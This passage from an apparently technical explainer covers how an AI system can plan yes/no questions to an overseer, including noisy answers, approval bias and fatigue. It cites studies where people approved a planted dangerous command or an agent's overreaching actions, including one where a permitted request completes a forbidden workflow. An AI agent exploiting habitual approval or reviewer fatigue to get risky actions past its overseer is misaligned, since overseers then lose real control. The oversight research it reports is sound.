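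### How evenly newer models split a list

Potash (2026), in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, gave six recent models a stricter task. A questioner saw between 4 and 1,024 opening paragraphs from Wikipedia and had to identify one of them. A second copy of the same model saw only the chosen paragraph and answered the questions. The questioner got exactly as many yes/no questions as perfect halving would need (ten for 1,024 paragraphs), so an uneven split could leave it with more than one candidate. In one game with 16 paragraphs, Claude Opus 5 used its four questions to cut the list to 9, then 5, 3 and 2. Every answer was correct, but it had to guess between the last two paragraphs and chose the wrong one.

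The five best models together won 95% of games with four paragraphs and 55% with 1,024. This table compares the models' opening questions with their results over all 68 games:

| Model | "Yes" answers to the opening question | Information at that rate | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 1.00 bits | 56 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41% | 0.98 bits | 55 |
| Grok 4.6 | 34% | 0.93 bits | 51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 1.00 bits | 49 |
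| GLM-5.3 | 44% | 0.99 bits | 45 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22% | 0.76 bits | 28 |

Potash reports a correlation of 0.88 between information and games won. Nearly all of that correlation comes from Claude Opus 5, and the two are unrelated among the other five models. Even the figure for Claude Opus 5 is hard to interpret, because the copy answering the questions often said "no" when the right answer was "yes", which lowers the share of "yes" answers regardless of how good the question was. Wrong answers account for roughly half of the study's losses.

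With 16 paragraphs, most of the models opened by asking whether the subject was a person. With 64 or more, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 used about a quarter of their questions to ask about the titles, for instance whether the title began with a numeral or a letter from A to G. By counting titles, a model can choose such a question so that it splits the list exactly in half. These two models were also the only ones whose opening questions yielded a full bit of information.

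Yes/no questions can also halve a range of numbers. *Sherlock Your Queries* (2025) includes a game with 100 whole numbers in which DeepSeek and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model halved the range almost perfectly. A 7-billion-parameter version also tried halving but made logical errors and repeated itself, and the smallest version checked fixed intervals one by one until it ran out of turns.

An overseer's wishes have no natural order, so any numbering of the candidate reports would be arbitrary. The system could ask whether the right report is among the first eight, but the overseer would have to read all eight to answer. Questions about meaning split the list less evenly but are much easier for the overseer to answer.

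### Whether reasoning helps

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they reply. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira, 2026) tested whether this improves their questions. The model had up to 30 turns to identify one of the world's 40 most populous cities, and each city was the target three times. In one version the model saw the list of cities still possible, and in the other it saw only the conversation so far. A separate model answered the questions, and another removed cities from the list.

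| Model | Reasoning | Solved, list visible | Turns, list visible | Solved, list hidden | Turns, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | yes | 100% | 7.1 | 93% | 14.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | no | 100% | 8.0 | 10% | 29.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | yes | 100% | 8.9 | 94% | 15.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | no | 77% | 16.0 | 8% | 29.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 100% | 9.3 | 81% | 18.7 |

Because the game ends only when the model names the city, the best possible plan with a free choice of question averages 5.8 turns. When it could see the list, the larger Qwen model with reasoning took about 1.3 turns more than that, and turning reasoning off added less than one turn. Showing the model an up-to-date list of candidates saves an overseer more turns than reasoning does, and roughly halves the number of turns even for the models that reason.

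With the list hidden, reasoning raised the share of games solved from almost none to nearly all. Better questions explain only part of this gain. Without reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 4.95 of the 5.32 bits needed to identify a city, which leaves close to one city on average, but it named the city in just 8% of games because it didn't put the answers together. A system that keeps an explicit belief avoids this failure because it can check after each answer whether it can stop asking.

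Pedrozo and colleagues also extracted the alternative questions that the reasoning models had considered, between five and ten per turn. The models picked the best one only 19% to 36% of the time. This doesn't necessarily show poor judgement, because the study scored each alternative by what it would have revealed about the actual target. Under this method, a wild guess that happens to be right counts as the best question, with 5.32 bits on the first turn. With the list visible, the larger model's best alternatives averaged 1.40 bits, although the expected gain from a yes/no question is at most 1 bit. A fair test would compare the expected gains, which a model can estimate before it hears the answer.

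### Better questions in Battleship

Grand and colleagues studied a version of Battleship in which a captain looks for ships hidden on an 8 × 8 grid. The captain can fire up to 40 shots and ask a partner who sees the whole board up to 15 yes/no questions. The researchers recorded 42 people playing 126 games, then had language models play as captain on the same boards.

They improved the models' play in stages. In the first, greedy choice, a program used a large sample of possible boards to score the model's draft questions by expected information gain, then picked the highest-scoring one. This raised the expected information gain by up to 0.227 bits per question. The maximum possible was 0.531 bits, because the calculation allowed for one wrong answer in ten. The share of questions that could reveal nothing new fell from 18.5% to 0.2% for Llama 4 Scout and from 14.6% to 1.2% for GPT-4o.

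The better questions got the two models more information from their partner but hardly improved their aim. On a targeting score from 0 to 1, which rewards hits and penalises wasted shots, they gained less than 0.03. The scores rose much more when the program also chose the shots, using the same sample of boards, and compared the chance of a hit now with the expected chance after one more question. Llama 4 Scout went from 0.37 to 0.76 and GPT-4o from 0.45 to 0.78. GPT-5 on its own scored 0.72.

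GPT-5 and the human players asked about 8 questions per game, while the weaker models asked 14 or 15 and tended to ask them all at the start. Part of the better players' skill was saving some questions until earlier shots had shown what was still unclear. GPT-5 did not benefit significantly from having the program choose its questions or shots. Newer models may therefore need less help of this kind, though none of the Battleship tests compared them with an exact plan.

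With the quarterly report, too, a system can ask an excellent question about fiscal quarters and still produce the wrong report if it fails to use the answer. The number of questions doesn't measure this, so a comparison of two methods should also check how often the finished work is right.

### Looking a few questions ahead

Between greedy choice and a full plan there is a middle course. The system imagines the answers to each question, imagines the next questions after each answer, and stops after a few levels. Uncertainty of Thoughts, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2024, applied this to language models. Chopra and Shah (2025), in *Feedback-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Information Seeking in Goal-Oriented Conversations*, build on it and describe how it scores questions:

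1. The model drafts several questions and sorts the candidates into those that imply a "yes" and those that imply a "no".
2. It does the same for each of the smaller groups, down to a fixed depth.
3. Each imagined question earns its information gain, reduced if the split is uneven, and the system adds up these rewards along every path.
4. Working back from the ends of the paths, the system weights the two answers to a question by their probabilities. Where several follow-up questions are possible, it takes the average of their scores.
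5. It asks the opening question with the highest total.

The recursion for expected remaining questions assumes that the system will ask the best follow-up, whereas step 4 averages the good follow-ups with the poor ones. Step 4 therefore scores an opening question too low if it leads to one excellent follow-up and two useless ones.

Choosing the opening question that gains the most information over two questions can also lead to more questions overall. With the five report formats, opening with "PDF?" gains 1.57 bits on average over two questions, and opening with "PDF or plain text?" gains 1.88. "PDF?" looks worse because it often settles the format after one answer, leaving nothing more to learn. The system can correct for this by adding the average number of questions asked within the two levels to the average entropy that remains. The totals are 1.62 + 0.61 = 2.23 for "PDF?" and 2 + 0.31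 = 2.31 for "PDF or plain text?", which match the true average number of questions to two decimal places.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. With three drafts for each group and three levels, the model has to draft questions for 1 + 6 + 36 = 43 groups before it asks anything. Chopra and Shah reduce this with Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs also use. The system follows one path at a time instead of expanding the whole tree. It favours questions that have scored well so far but also tries ones it has rarely tried, simulates a few random steps further to estimate a question's value, and updates the scores along the path. It then keeps the tree for later conversations and gives a bonus to questions that led to success in similar cases.

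They tested the method on two sets of medical dialogues and one set of technical faults, with a language model playing the patient or customer. These are the results with GPT-4o. "Direct" means that the model simply wrote each question, and the turns are averages over the solved cases only:

| Test | Method | Solved | Turns | Search calls per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 diseases | Direct | 73% | 3.5 | none |
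| | Uncertainty of Thoughts | 83% | 1.2 | 0.17 |
| | Tree search with feedback | 99% | 2.2 | 0.05 |
| 15 diseases | Direct | 81% | 4.0 | none |
| | Uncertainty of Thoughts | 89% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| | Tree search with feedback | 90% | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| 153 faults | Direct | 44% | 14.9 | none |
| | Uncertainty of Thoughts | 59% | 8.1 | 41.9 |
| | Tree search with feedback | 73% | 10.4 | 2.9 |

Across all the tests, tree search used about a tenth as many model calls. It also solved more cases, but its successful conversations were longer. The extra cases alone can't account for this, because even if each had taken the maximum number of turns (6 for the diseases and 20 for the faults), the averages would have risen by less than they did. Tree search therefore saves computation and improves accuracy but asks more questions, so it is not the obvious choice for an overseer who is short of time.

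Both lookahead methods needed fewer turns than direct questioning. But Chopra and Shah did not test a system that scores draft questions one at a time, so their experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from looking ahead and how much from scoring questions at all. The benefit of search may be small. Zhou and colleagues, in *From Passive to Active Reasoning*, found that tree search and further training brought only modest gains on tasks where a model must ask for missing information.

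Reusing the tree also depends on cases sharing the same list of candidates. A help desk can reuse its tree because it faces the same 153 faults every day. If an overseer asks for a new kind of report each week, the system has little to reuse, though it could reuse a tree for the quarterly report.

When a great deal is unclear, success seems to depend more on continuing to ask useful questions than on getting the first one exactly right, according to Zitnik Lab's *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*. In the same tests, models usually did better when they read each answer before asking again than when they sent the same number of questions all at once. A system that rescores its drafts after every answer gets that benefit without any lookahead.

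### Choosing a method

The stopping condition comes first, because it determines what to measure. If the system can act before it knows the true candidate, as the robot can, it should score questions by what they reveal about that decision. Getting this wrong cost more in the permissions example than any shortage of planning. After that, the choice depends mainly on the form and length of the question list:

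| Situation | Method |
|---|---|
| The system must identify the candidate and may ask about any grouping | Halve the list if the candidates are equally likely; otherwise use Huffman's plan |
| The list of questions is fixed, and the recursion finishes in the time available | Ask the question with the fewest expected remaining questions |
| The task depends on too many permissions for the recursion | Use the inverse-coverage-ratio rule |
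| The list of questions is fixed but too long for the recursion | Ask the question with the most information about the decision, after checking the best few two questions ahead |
| A language model drafts new questions after each answer | Score five to ten drafts by information gain and rescore after every answer |

How long the recursion takes depends on how many states it has to consider, so no fixed number of items makes it too slow. It handled Dutta and colleagues' tables of 100 items because a limited list of attributes can produce only some of the possible groups, but it was already slow with 14 permissions in the simulated building. Before committing to an exact plan, a system can count the states it would have to consider.

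Computing time matters less if the overseer doesn't have to wait for it. A system that starts from a fixed list can work out the entire plan before its first question and then reply instantly. If it chooses greedily, it can score the next questions for both possible answers while the overseer reads the current one. Exact planning is most worthwhile for tasks that recur often, because the system computes the plan once and saves a fraction of a question every time. For a single task with rough probabilities, that fraction is usually smaller than the error in the estimates, and greedy choice is good enough if it targets the right unknown. The exceptions are lists where two questions together reveal something that neither reveals alone, and looking two questions ahead will catch most of those.

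## Allowing for wrong answers

The question plans so far rely on every answer being correct. When an answer contradicts a candidate, a system that allows for mistakes lowers that candidate's probability instead of ruling it out. It then needs more questions to reach the same certainty, and some questions that used to score well become useless.

### What one wrong answer in ten costs

Suppose the overseer's error rate is 10%, whether the right answer is "yes" or "no", and each mistake is independent of the others. In Bayes' rule, the chance of hearing "yes" is now 0.9 under a candidate that implies "yes" and 0.1 under one that implies "no". Starting from an even belief, a "yes" gives

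0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

Longer runs of answers are easier to follow using odds, the probability of one possibility divided by that of the other. Each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each "no" divides them by 9. A "yes" and a "no" cancel out, so the odds depend only on the lead, the number of answers on one side minus the number on the other. A lead of one gives odds of 9 to 1 (90%), a lead of two gives 81 to 1 (98.8%), and a lead of three gives 729 to 1 (99.9%). Reaching 99% certainty requires odds of at least 99 to 1, so the system has to keep asking until the lead is three.

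Each answer moves the lead one step towards the truth with probability 0.9 and one step away from it with probability 0.1, a net 0.8 steps per question. The questioning ends three steps on the right side 729 times in 730 and three steps on the wrong side once, so the average final position is 3 × 728/730 = 2.99 steps. Dividing by 0.8 gives an average of 3.74 questions. The same calculation works for other error rates:

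| Error rate | Most information one answer can give | Lead needed for 99% | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92 bits | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.71 bits | 2 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 3 | 3.7 |
| 20% | 0.28 bits | 4 | 6.6 |
| 30% | 0.12 bits | 6 | 14.8 |

The second column is 1 − h(ε), where ε is the error rate and h(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. An answer has at most 1 bit of entropy, and h(ε) of that comes from the overseer's mistakes. With a 10% error rate, this leaves at most 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, the limit Grand and colleagues used in their Battleship experiments.

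Two questions are not enough to settle a 1-bit doubt, even though the first answer provides 0.531 bits, more than half of what is needed. If the answers agree, the second provides only 0.211 bits and the third 0.030, because the system can predict each answer more confidently than the one before.

Stopping at a fixed lead is a simple case of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to decide when a cheap AI judge's verdict is worth checking with a person.

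### Questions the overseer can only guess at

An error rate that is the same for every question lowers every score by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking. The ranking changes when some questions are harder to answer than others. Suppose the overseer of the quarterly report answers the question about quarters wrongly 10% of the time and the one about returns wrongly 25% of the time. The overseer doesn't understand a third question, whether to convert foreign sales at the average exchange rate, and would answer it at random.

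| Question | Chance of hearing "yes" | Answer uncertainty | Expected noise | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal quarters? | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Net of returns? | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Average exchange rate? | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Information gain is the answer uncertainty minus the expected noise, H(A | C). A system that ranks questions by answer uncertainty alone puts the best question last. It may also keep asking about the exchange rate, because a random answer never becomes more predictable.

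*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) reports a simulation that tested ways of choosing questions to find out which of four economic theories best described how a person chooses between gambles. Each question offered two gambles, and the simulated person chose almost at random when the two were about equally attractive. Picking the question whose answer was most uncertain did significantly worse than picking questions at random, probably because it favoured those pairs. Picking questions by information gain did better than random.

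### When no answer is final

The recursion for the expected number of remaining questions stops when the answers have proved something. If answers can be wrong, they never prove anything, so the designer has to choose a probability at which to stop, such as 99%. The system also has to plan using probabilities over the candidates instead of a list of those not yet ruled out, and a later answer can undo the effect of an earlier one.

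Take a single even doubt and an error rate of 10%, and let V0, V1 and V2 be the expected remaining questions at leads of zero, one and two:

- V0 = 1 + V1
- V1 = 1 + 0.82 × V2 + 0.18 × V0
- V2 = 1 + 0.11 × V1

At a lead of one, the belief is 0.9, so the probability that the next answer agrees with it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. V0 and V1 depend on each other, so the system can't work backwards from the end. Solving the equations together gives V0 = 3.74, as before, V1 = 2.74 and V2 = 1.30.

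In the permissions example with probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, a "yes" to permission 2 raises its probability only from 0.1 to 0.5, because the "yes" is as likely to be a mistake as a correct answer. A robot that treated this answer as final would be wrong half the time.

The robot starts out 90% sure about each of the three permissions, the same as a lead of one, so settling any of them with 99% certainty takes 2.74 questions on average. If it follows the earlier plan and settles each permission before moving on, it needs about 5.7 questions instead of 2.09. Planning over all three beliefs together can't do worse, but it takes far more computation. If each permission's lead can range from three refusals to three grants, each permission has seven states instead of three, so 14 permissions have about 680 billion combined states instead of 4.8 million.

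Gan, Jia and Li (2021), in *Greedy Approximation Algorithms for Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, study the general problem of using as few questions as possible while keeping the chance of a wrong conclusion below a chosen limit. The best plan is usually too hard to compute, so they develop greedy methods. They prove that these methods need more questions on average than the best plan by a factor that grows only slowly with the number of candidates and doesn't depend on the number of available questions. The factor is larger when some answers barely distinguish the candidates, as when the overseer is nearly guessing.

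Engineers often use a simpler version. In *Adaptive Beam Alignment using Noisy Twenty Questions Estimation with Trained Questioner*, Sun and Zhou (2026) find the direction of a radio signal by giving every sector of the sky a probability, updating the probabilities after each unreliable measurement, and stopping when one sector's probability passes a chosen threshold or the measurement budget runs out. A busy overseer would probably welcome a similar limit on the number of questions.

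### Noisy twenty questions

Greedy choice has a much stronger guarantee if the system may ask about any group of possibilities. Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman (2012), in *Twenty Questions with Noise*, consider a target that can lie anywhere on a continuous scale, such as a point on a line. Each question asks whether the target is in some set of points, and the answers contain random errors of a known kind. The goal is to have the least expected entropy after a fixed number of questions. They prove that asking whichever question reduces entropy most right now is also the best policy over the whole series. The proof goes as follows:

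1. The gain from a question depends only on the probability that the target is in the set. With equal error rates for "yes" and "no", the best probability is 1/2 and the gain is 1 − h(ε).
2. On a continuous scale, the questioner can always find a set with exactly that probability, whatever the earlier answers were. The best available gain is therefore the same in every state.
3. The last question removes 1 − h(ε) bits on average from any belief. The one before it can't make the last question more valuable, so it should simply remove as much entropy as it can. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first question.

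In the example of the five report formats, an even first split was a mistake because it left awkward weights for the later questions, a problem that never arises with a continuous target.

The theorem also shows how questions should change after an unreliable answer. Suppose there are eight equally likely candidates and answers are wrong 10% of the time. The system asks whether the true candidate is among the first four and hears "yes". Each of those four now has a probability of 0.225, and each of the other four has a probability of 0.025. A system that trusted the answer would next ask about candidates 1 and 2, which have a combined probability of 0.45. Asking about candidates 1, 2, 5 and 6 would split the probability exactly in half (0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5), and would check the first answer while narrowing down the candidates. But this question gains 0.531 bits of information, compared with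 0.526 for the simpler one, so the system can ask the overseer the simpler question with little loss.

Jedynak and colleagues warn that their argument doesn't extend easily to a target with separate possible values, such as a list of candidate reports. With a long list, the system can split its belief almost evenly at first, and the theorem is a good guide. Once one candidate has 90% of the belief, no question can split it evenly and the gains shrink, as they did with the repeated question. Minimising entropy after a fixed number of questions also differs slightly from reaching 99% certainty as soon as possible. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (2017) extends the result to learning one person's tastes from comparisons, provided the system can construct any items it needs to compare.

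Another version of the game limits the number of wrong answers instead of their rate. Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2018) show in *The entropy of lies* that if at most *k* answers are false, the best strategy takes roughly H + *k* × H<sub>2</sub> questions, where H is the entropy, *p* is each candidate's probability, and H<sub>2</sub> is the average of log<sub>2</sub> log<sub>2</sub> (1/*p*) over the candidates. With 1,024 equally likely candidates, H is 10 and H<sub>2</sub> is 3.3, so guarding against one false answer takes a little over three extra questions.

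### Edge cutting for a fixed list of questions

Most systems have to choose questions from a restricted list, so they can't ask about every possible group of candidates. For this case, Golovin, Krause and Ray developed edge cutting, which turns a problem with wrong answers into one without them. Each candidate gets a separate copy for every pattern of answers the overseer might give if that candidate were true. For example, if the overseer will get exactly one of five questions wrong, each candidate becomes five copies with a fifth of its probability apiece. Each copy fixes the answer to every question, so the system can strike out copies as before. It only needs to find which candidate the true copy belongs to, not which copy is true.

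1. The system draws an edge between every two copies that belong to different candidates. The weight of the edge is the product of their probabilities.
2. An answer cuts an edge if it rules out the copy at either end.
3. The system asks the question that it expects to cut the most weight.
4. It stops when no edges are left, because all the surviving copies then belong to one candidate.

Suppose the system needs to know whether the overseer wants sales before or after returns, and there is an even chance that the overseer uses the word "net" the wrong way round. That makes four copies, each with a probability of 0.25:

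| What the overseer wants | Use of "net" | "Do you want net figures?" | "Are net figures the smaller ones?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales after returns | correct | yes | yes |
| Sales after returns | reversed | no | no |
| Sales before returns | correct | no | yes |
| Sales before returns | reversed | yes | no |

The answer to either question alone leaves the two wishes equally likely, so each question has an information gain of zero. Both questions are still useful under edge cutting. There are four edges, each with a weight of 1/16. Any answer to either question leaves one copy of each wish, and therefore one edge, so it cuts three quarters of the weight. Asking the other question then cuts the last edge.

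Golovin and colleagues built larger cases of this kind to show how badly greedy information gain can do. With 1,024 candidates, the answer to one question determines how to read the answers to ten others, and the eleven answers together identify the candidate. Since none of these questions is informative alone, a system that chooses questions by information gain asks about the candidates one at a time and needs about 512 questions on average. Looking two questions ahead would also reveal the better plan.

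They gave a proof that edge cutting takes at most 2 ln(1/*p*) + 1 times as many questions as the best plan, where *p* is the probability of the least likely copy. Jia, Navidi and colleagues (2023) report in *Optimal Decision Tree and Adaptive Submodular Ranking with Noisy Outcomes* that the proof relied on a flawed claim. The corrected bound also grows with the logarithm of the number of questions on the list.

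A more practical difficulty is that each candidate needs 2<sup>20</sup> copies if any of 20 answers may be wrong. Golovin and colleagues therefore offer a fast approximation, in which the system adds up the squared probabilities of the candidates and asks the question expected to raise that sum most. The sum is the chance that two candidates drawn at random from the belief are the same, so the approximation is close to the agreement score that Ellis and colleagues used for reward functions. In the gambles test, it clearly beat information gain when the theories had fixed parameters, but information gain did slightly better when the parameters were uncertain. Because the approximation considers only the candidates' probabilities, it loses the main advantage of the full method, and both questions about "net" score zero again.

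Another variant keeps all the edges and reduces their weights according to how well each candidate predicted the answer. This needs a correction for questions whose answer is a coin toss. Such an answer has probability 0.5 under every candidate, so it would shrink every edge to 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/4 of its weight and give the question a high score, even though the answer is uninformative. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) adds a term that reduces the score of such a question to zero.

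### Slips and settled misunderstandings

All these calculations depend on what kind of mistakes the overseer makes. A slip, such as clicking the wrong button, is unlikely to happen again when the system repeats the question. With an error rate of 10%, the majority of three answers is wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. The system can skip the third question if the first two answers agree, so it asks 2.18 questions on average.

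That 2.8% is an average of two different cases. If the first two answers agree, the chance of error is only 1.2%. If they disagree, the third answer decides alone, and the chance of error is still 10%. A system that updates its probabilities correctly after each answer asks again in the second case.

Repetition can also make a whole question plan reliable, but it takes more questions. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, a plan of ten questions, enough to identify one of 1,024 candidates, succeeds only 0.9<sup>10</sup> = 35% of the time. Repeating each question until one answer leads by three raises that to 98.6% but takes an average of 37 questions in total. Because each answer provides at most 0.531 bits of information, any plan this reliable needs at least about 18 questions. *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation* (2019) applies a result by Kääriäinen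 that, in general, repeating questions turns a plan of *C* questions into one whose length grows roughly as *C* log *C* log log *C*.

None of this helps with a persistent misunderstanding. An overseer who thinks "fiscal quarter" means calendar quarter will give the same wrong answer every time. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, all because of such misunderstandings. After three "yes" answers to the same question, a system that assumes errors are independent slips will calculate a 99.9% chance that the answer is right, when the true figure is still 90%. If misunderstandings affect 5% of questions and slips cause the remaining errors, repeating a question can't raise the certainty above 95%.

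A second question helps only if the overseer could get the first wrong and still answer the second correctly. A question about a concrete result may work too, such as whether the first quarter should start in January. The system can also ask about something else for which the two readings would lead to different answers. Either way, the new question should not depend on the word that may have caused a wrong answer to the first.

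Jia and colleagues analyse mistakes that repetition can't remove. In their model, each candidate implies "yes", "no" or a random answer to each question, and the random answer stays the same however often the system asks. An answer eliminates only the candidates that definitely imply the opposite. The system must end up certain of the true candidate, so for each pair of candidates, the list has to contain a question to which one definitely implies "yes" and the other definitely implies "no". In tests on identifying toxic chemicals and learning simple classifiers, their method typically needed at most 20% more questions than a theoretical minimum. However, the method has to be told in advance which answers would be random. That is reasonable when the overseer has no opinion on a subject, but not when there is a misunderstanding that nobody has noticed.

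### The habit of saying "yes"

Overseers tend to approve bad actions more often than they reject good ones, because many questions from agents are requests for permission, which people usually grant. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed actions are bad, and the overseer approves 80 of those along with all 900 good ones. A "yes" then lowers the chance that an action is bad only from 10% to 8.2% (80 of 980). A "no" always identifies a bad action, but the overseer says it only 20 times. An answer provides 0.07 bits of information on average, compared with 0.47 from an overseer who is always right. Getting the chance below 1% would take eleven "yes" answers about the same action, even if the overseer considered it afresh each time.

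These made-up figures are realistic. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), up from 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show how many mistakes people make. To find out, the company had a research firm give coding tasks to 1,053 paid testers and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check, but neither fact easily explains such a high failure rate.

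People caught more in two other studies, though they still missed a lot. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Participants who had to approve or reject every action approved 40.3% of those that went beyond what the user had asked for. Seven of the 18 actions were bad, while Anthropic's testers faced only one bad action per session, and rare dangers are probably easier to miss.

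*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better prompts help people judge an agent's requests. For example, an agent might ask to send a file to an approved person after copying forbidden data into the file. Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt. The fourth column below applies the measured approval rates to the case where 10% of actions are bad.

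| What the prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Risk left after a "yes" | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 6.2% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 5.1% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 4.0% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 3.0% | 33.2 s |

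The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The risk halves from the first row to the last, but the time doubles. An answer to the fullest prompt carries about twice as much information as an answer to the first row's prompt (0.12 bits against 0.06), so the overseer gives about the same amount of information per second with either. The fullest prompt is still better in one way, because it can reduce the risk in one interruption instead of several.

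Many real prompts are closer to the first row. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found 31 reports of trouble in which the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For instance, approving a script with a routine name allows whatever code is inside it to run.

The system should therefore use one error rate for "yes" and another for "no". With the short description, a "yes" multiplies the odds that an action is safe by 0.917/0.55 = 1.7, while a "no" multiplies the odds that it is unsafe by 0.45/0.083 = 5.4. These two rates are enough for the system to calculate expected information gain in the usual way. An even split can also remain close to optimal when the rates are very different. If the overseer says "yes" whenever that is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong, the best question is one where "yes" is right with probability 0.62, which gains 0.114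 bits, compared with 0.108 bits for an even split.

Reversing the wording of a question changes which mistakes do harm. The system can ask "Should I keep the old drafts?" instead of "May I delete the old drafts?", so that an overseer who says "yes" out of habit stops the deletion instead of allowing it. Every "no" from the made-up overseer above would then be real permission, but the overseer would say "no" for only 180 of the 900 good actions. That may be a sensible trade-off for deletions and payments, but it would stall most routine work.

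### Fatigue

The error rate can also rise during a session. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early on, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for a slower version of this effect in 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The 400 reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Their approval of code written by people did not rise in the same way, so they weren't simply becoming more lenient. But the agents' code may have improved over the seven months of reviews, which would have justified approving more of it, and the researchers had no measure of code quality that could settle this.

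If answers do get worse with every question, the drawbacks of asking one include less reliable later answers as well as the time it takes. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every danger in the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. Sending all 125 proposed actions to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best policy sent 64% of the actions for review and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. The advantage of asking less follows from the assumed fatigue, so the simulation doesn't show how much review would be best for real people.

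Asking people fewer questions doesn't automatically make them more careful. Some of Yan's participants set rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions that still reached them. Their rules also changed which actions they saw, so they are not strictly comparable to the participants who didn't set rules.

Habitual approval can also mislead a system about later actions. If the system counts every "yes" as a sign of what the overseer wants, it will start with a higher probability that the overseer wants similar actions, and soon stop asking about them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to get on with the work. The system should give late, quick approvals less weight than early, considered ones.

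### Estimating the error rate

The most direct way to measure an overseer's error rate is to include some test questions with known answers, as Anthropic did with the dangerous command. The right answer must be "yes" for some and "no" for others, because the error rates on the two kinds of question can be very different. The system must also ensure that a wrong answer to a test question has no effect.

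Test questions take up the overseer's time, and a few of them give only a rough estimate of the error rate. If an overseer gets 2 out of 20 wrong, the estimate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. It is better to start from a typical error rate and adjust it gradually. For example, the system can begin as if it had already seen one mistake in ten answers, then add the real results. After 4 mistakes in 20 test questions, the estimate is then (1 + 4)/(10 + 20), or about 17%, instead of 20%.

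Asking the overseer the same question twice measures only slips. If slips occur at rate *s*, the two answers disagree with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*). For example, disagreement in 10% of pairs implies a slip rate of 5.3%. If later checks then show that 12% of all single answers were wrong, settled misunderstandings must affect about 7.5% of questions. The overseer may remember the first answer and repeat it for consistency, so some time should pass before the question is asked again.

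The overseer's error rate can also be estimated from a sample of decisions that they make twice, once quickly and once with care. Ham and colleagues do something similar with their AI judge. They have the judge and a person rate a pilot set of items, treat the person's verdicts as the truth, and estimate the judge's error rates from the differences. They add a safety margin because these estimates are uncertain. An overseer's quick answers could be compared with their careful ones in the same way, although a careful review can still contain the same misunderstanding.

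When the error rate is uncertain, overestimating it is safer than underestimating it. If the true rate is 10%, a system that assumes 20% waits for a lead of four instead of three and asks about 5 questions instead of 3.7. A system that assumes 1% stops after a single answer and is wrong ten times as often as assumed.

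## Putting several points into one question

When a system is fairly sure of several points, it can list them and ask, "Are all of these right?" A "yes" confirms the whole list, but a "no" shows only that at least one point is wrong, so the system then has to ask more questions to find out which.

### The two-point case

Suppose the system guesses that the overseer wants the quarterly report in euros instead of dollars, and on landscape pages instead of portrait ones. Each guess has a 0.9 chance of being right, and the two are independent. Asking about them separately always takes 2 questions. Asking about both at once can go three ways:

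- The overseer says "yes" (0.81), and the system has used 1 question.
- The overseer says "no" and then confirms euros (0.09). The page layout must be wrong, so 2 questions are enough.
- The overseer says "no" and then rejects euros (0.10). The layout could still be right or wrong, so the system needs a third question.

The average is 0.81 × 1 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.10 × 3 = 1.29 questions. No plan has a lower average, because Huffman's algorithm produces the best plan for two points (*Conjectures on Optimal Nested Generalized Group Testing Algorithm*, 2018).

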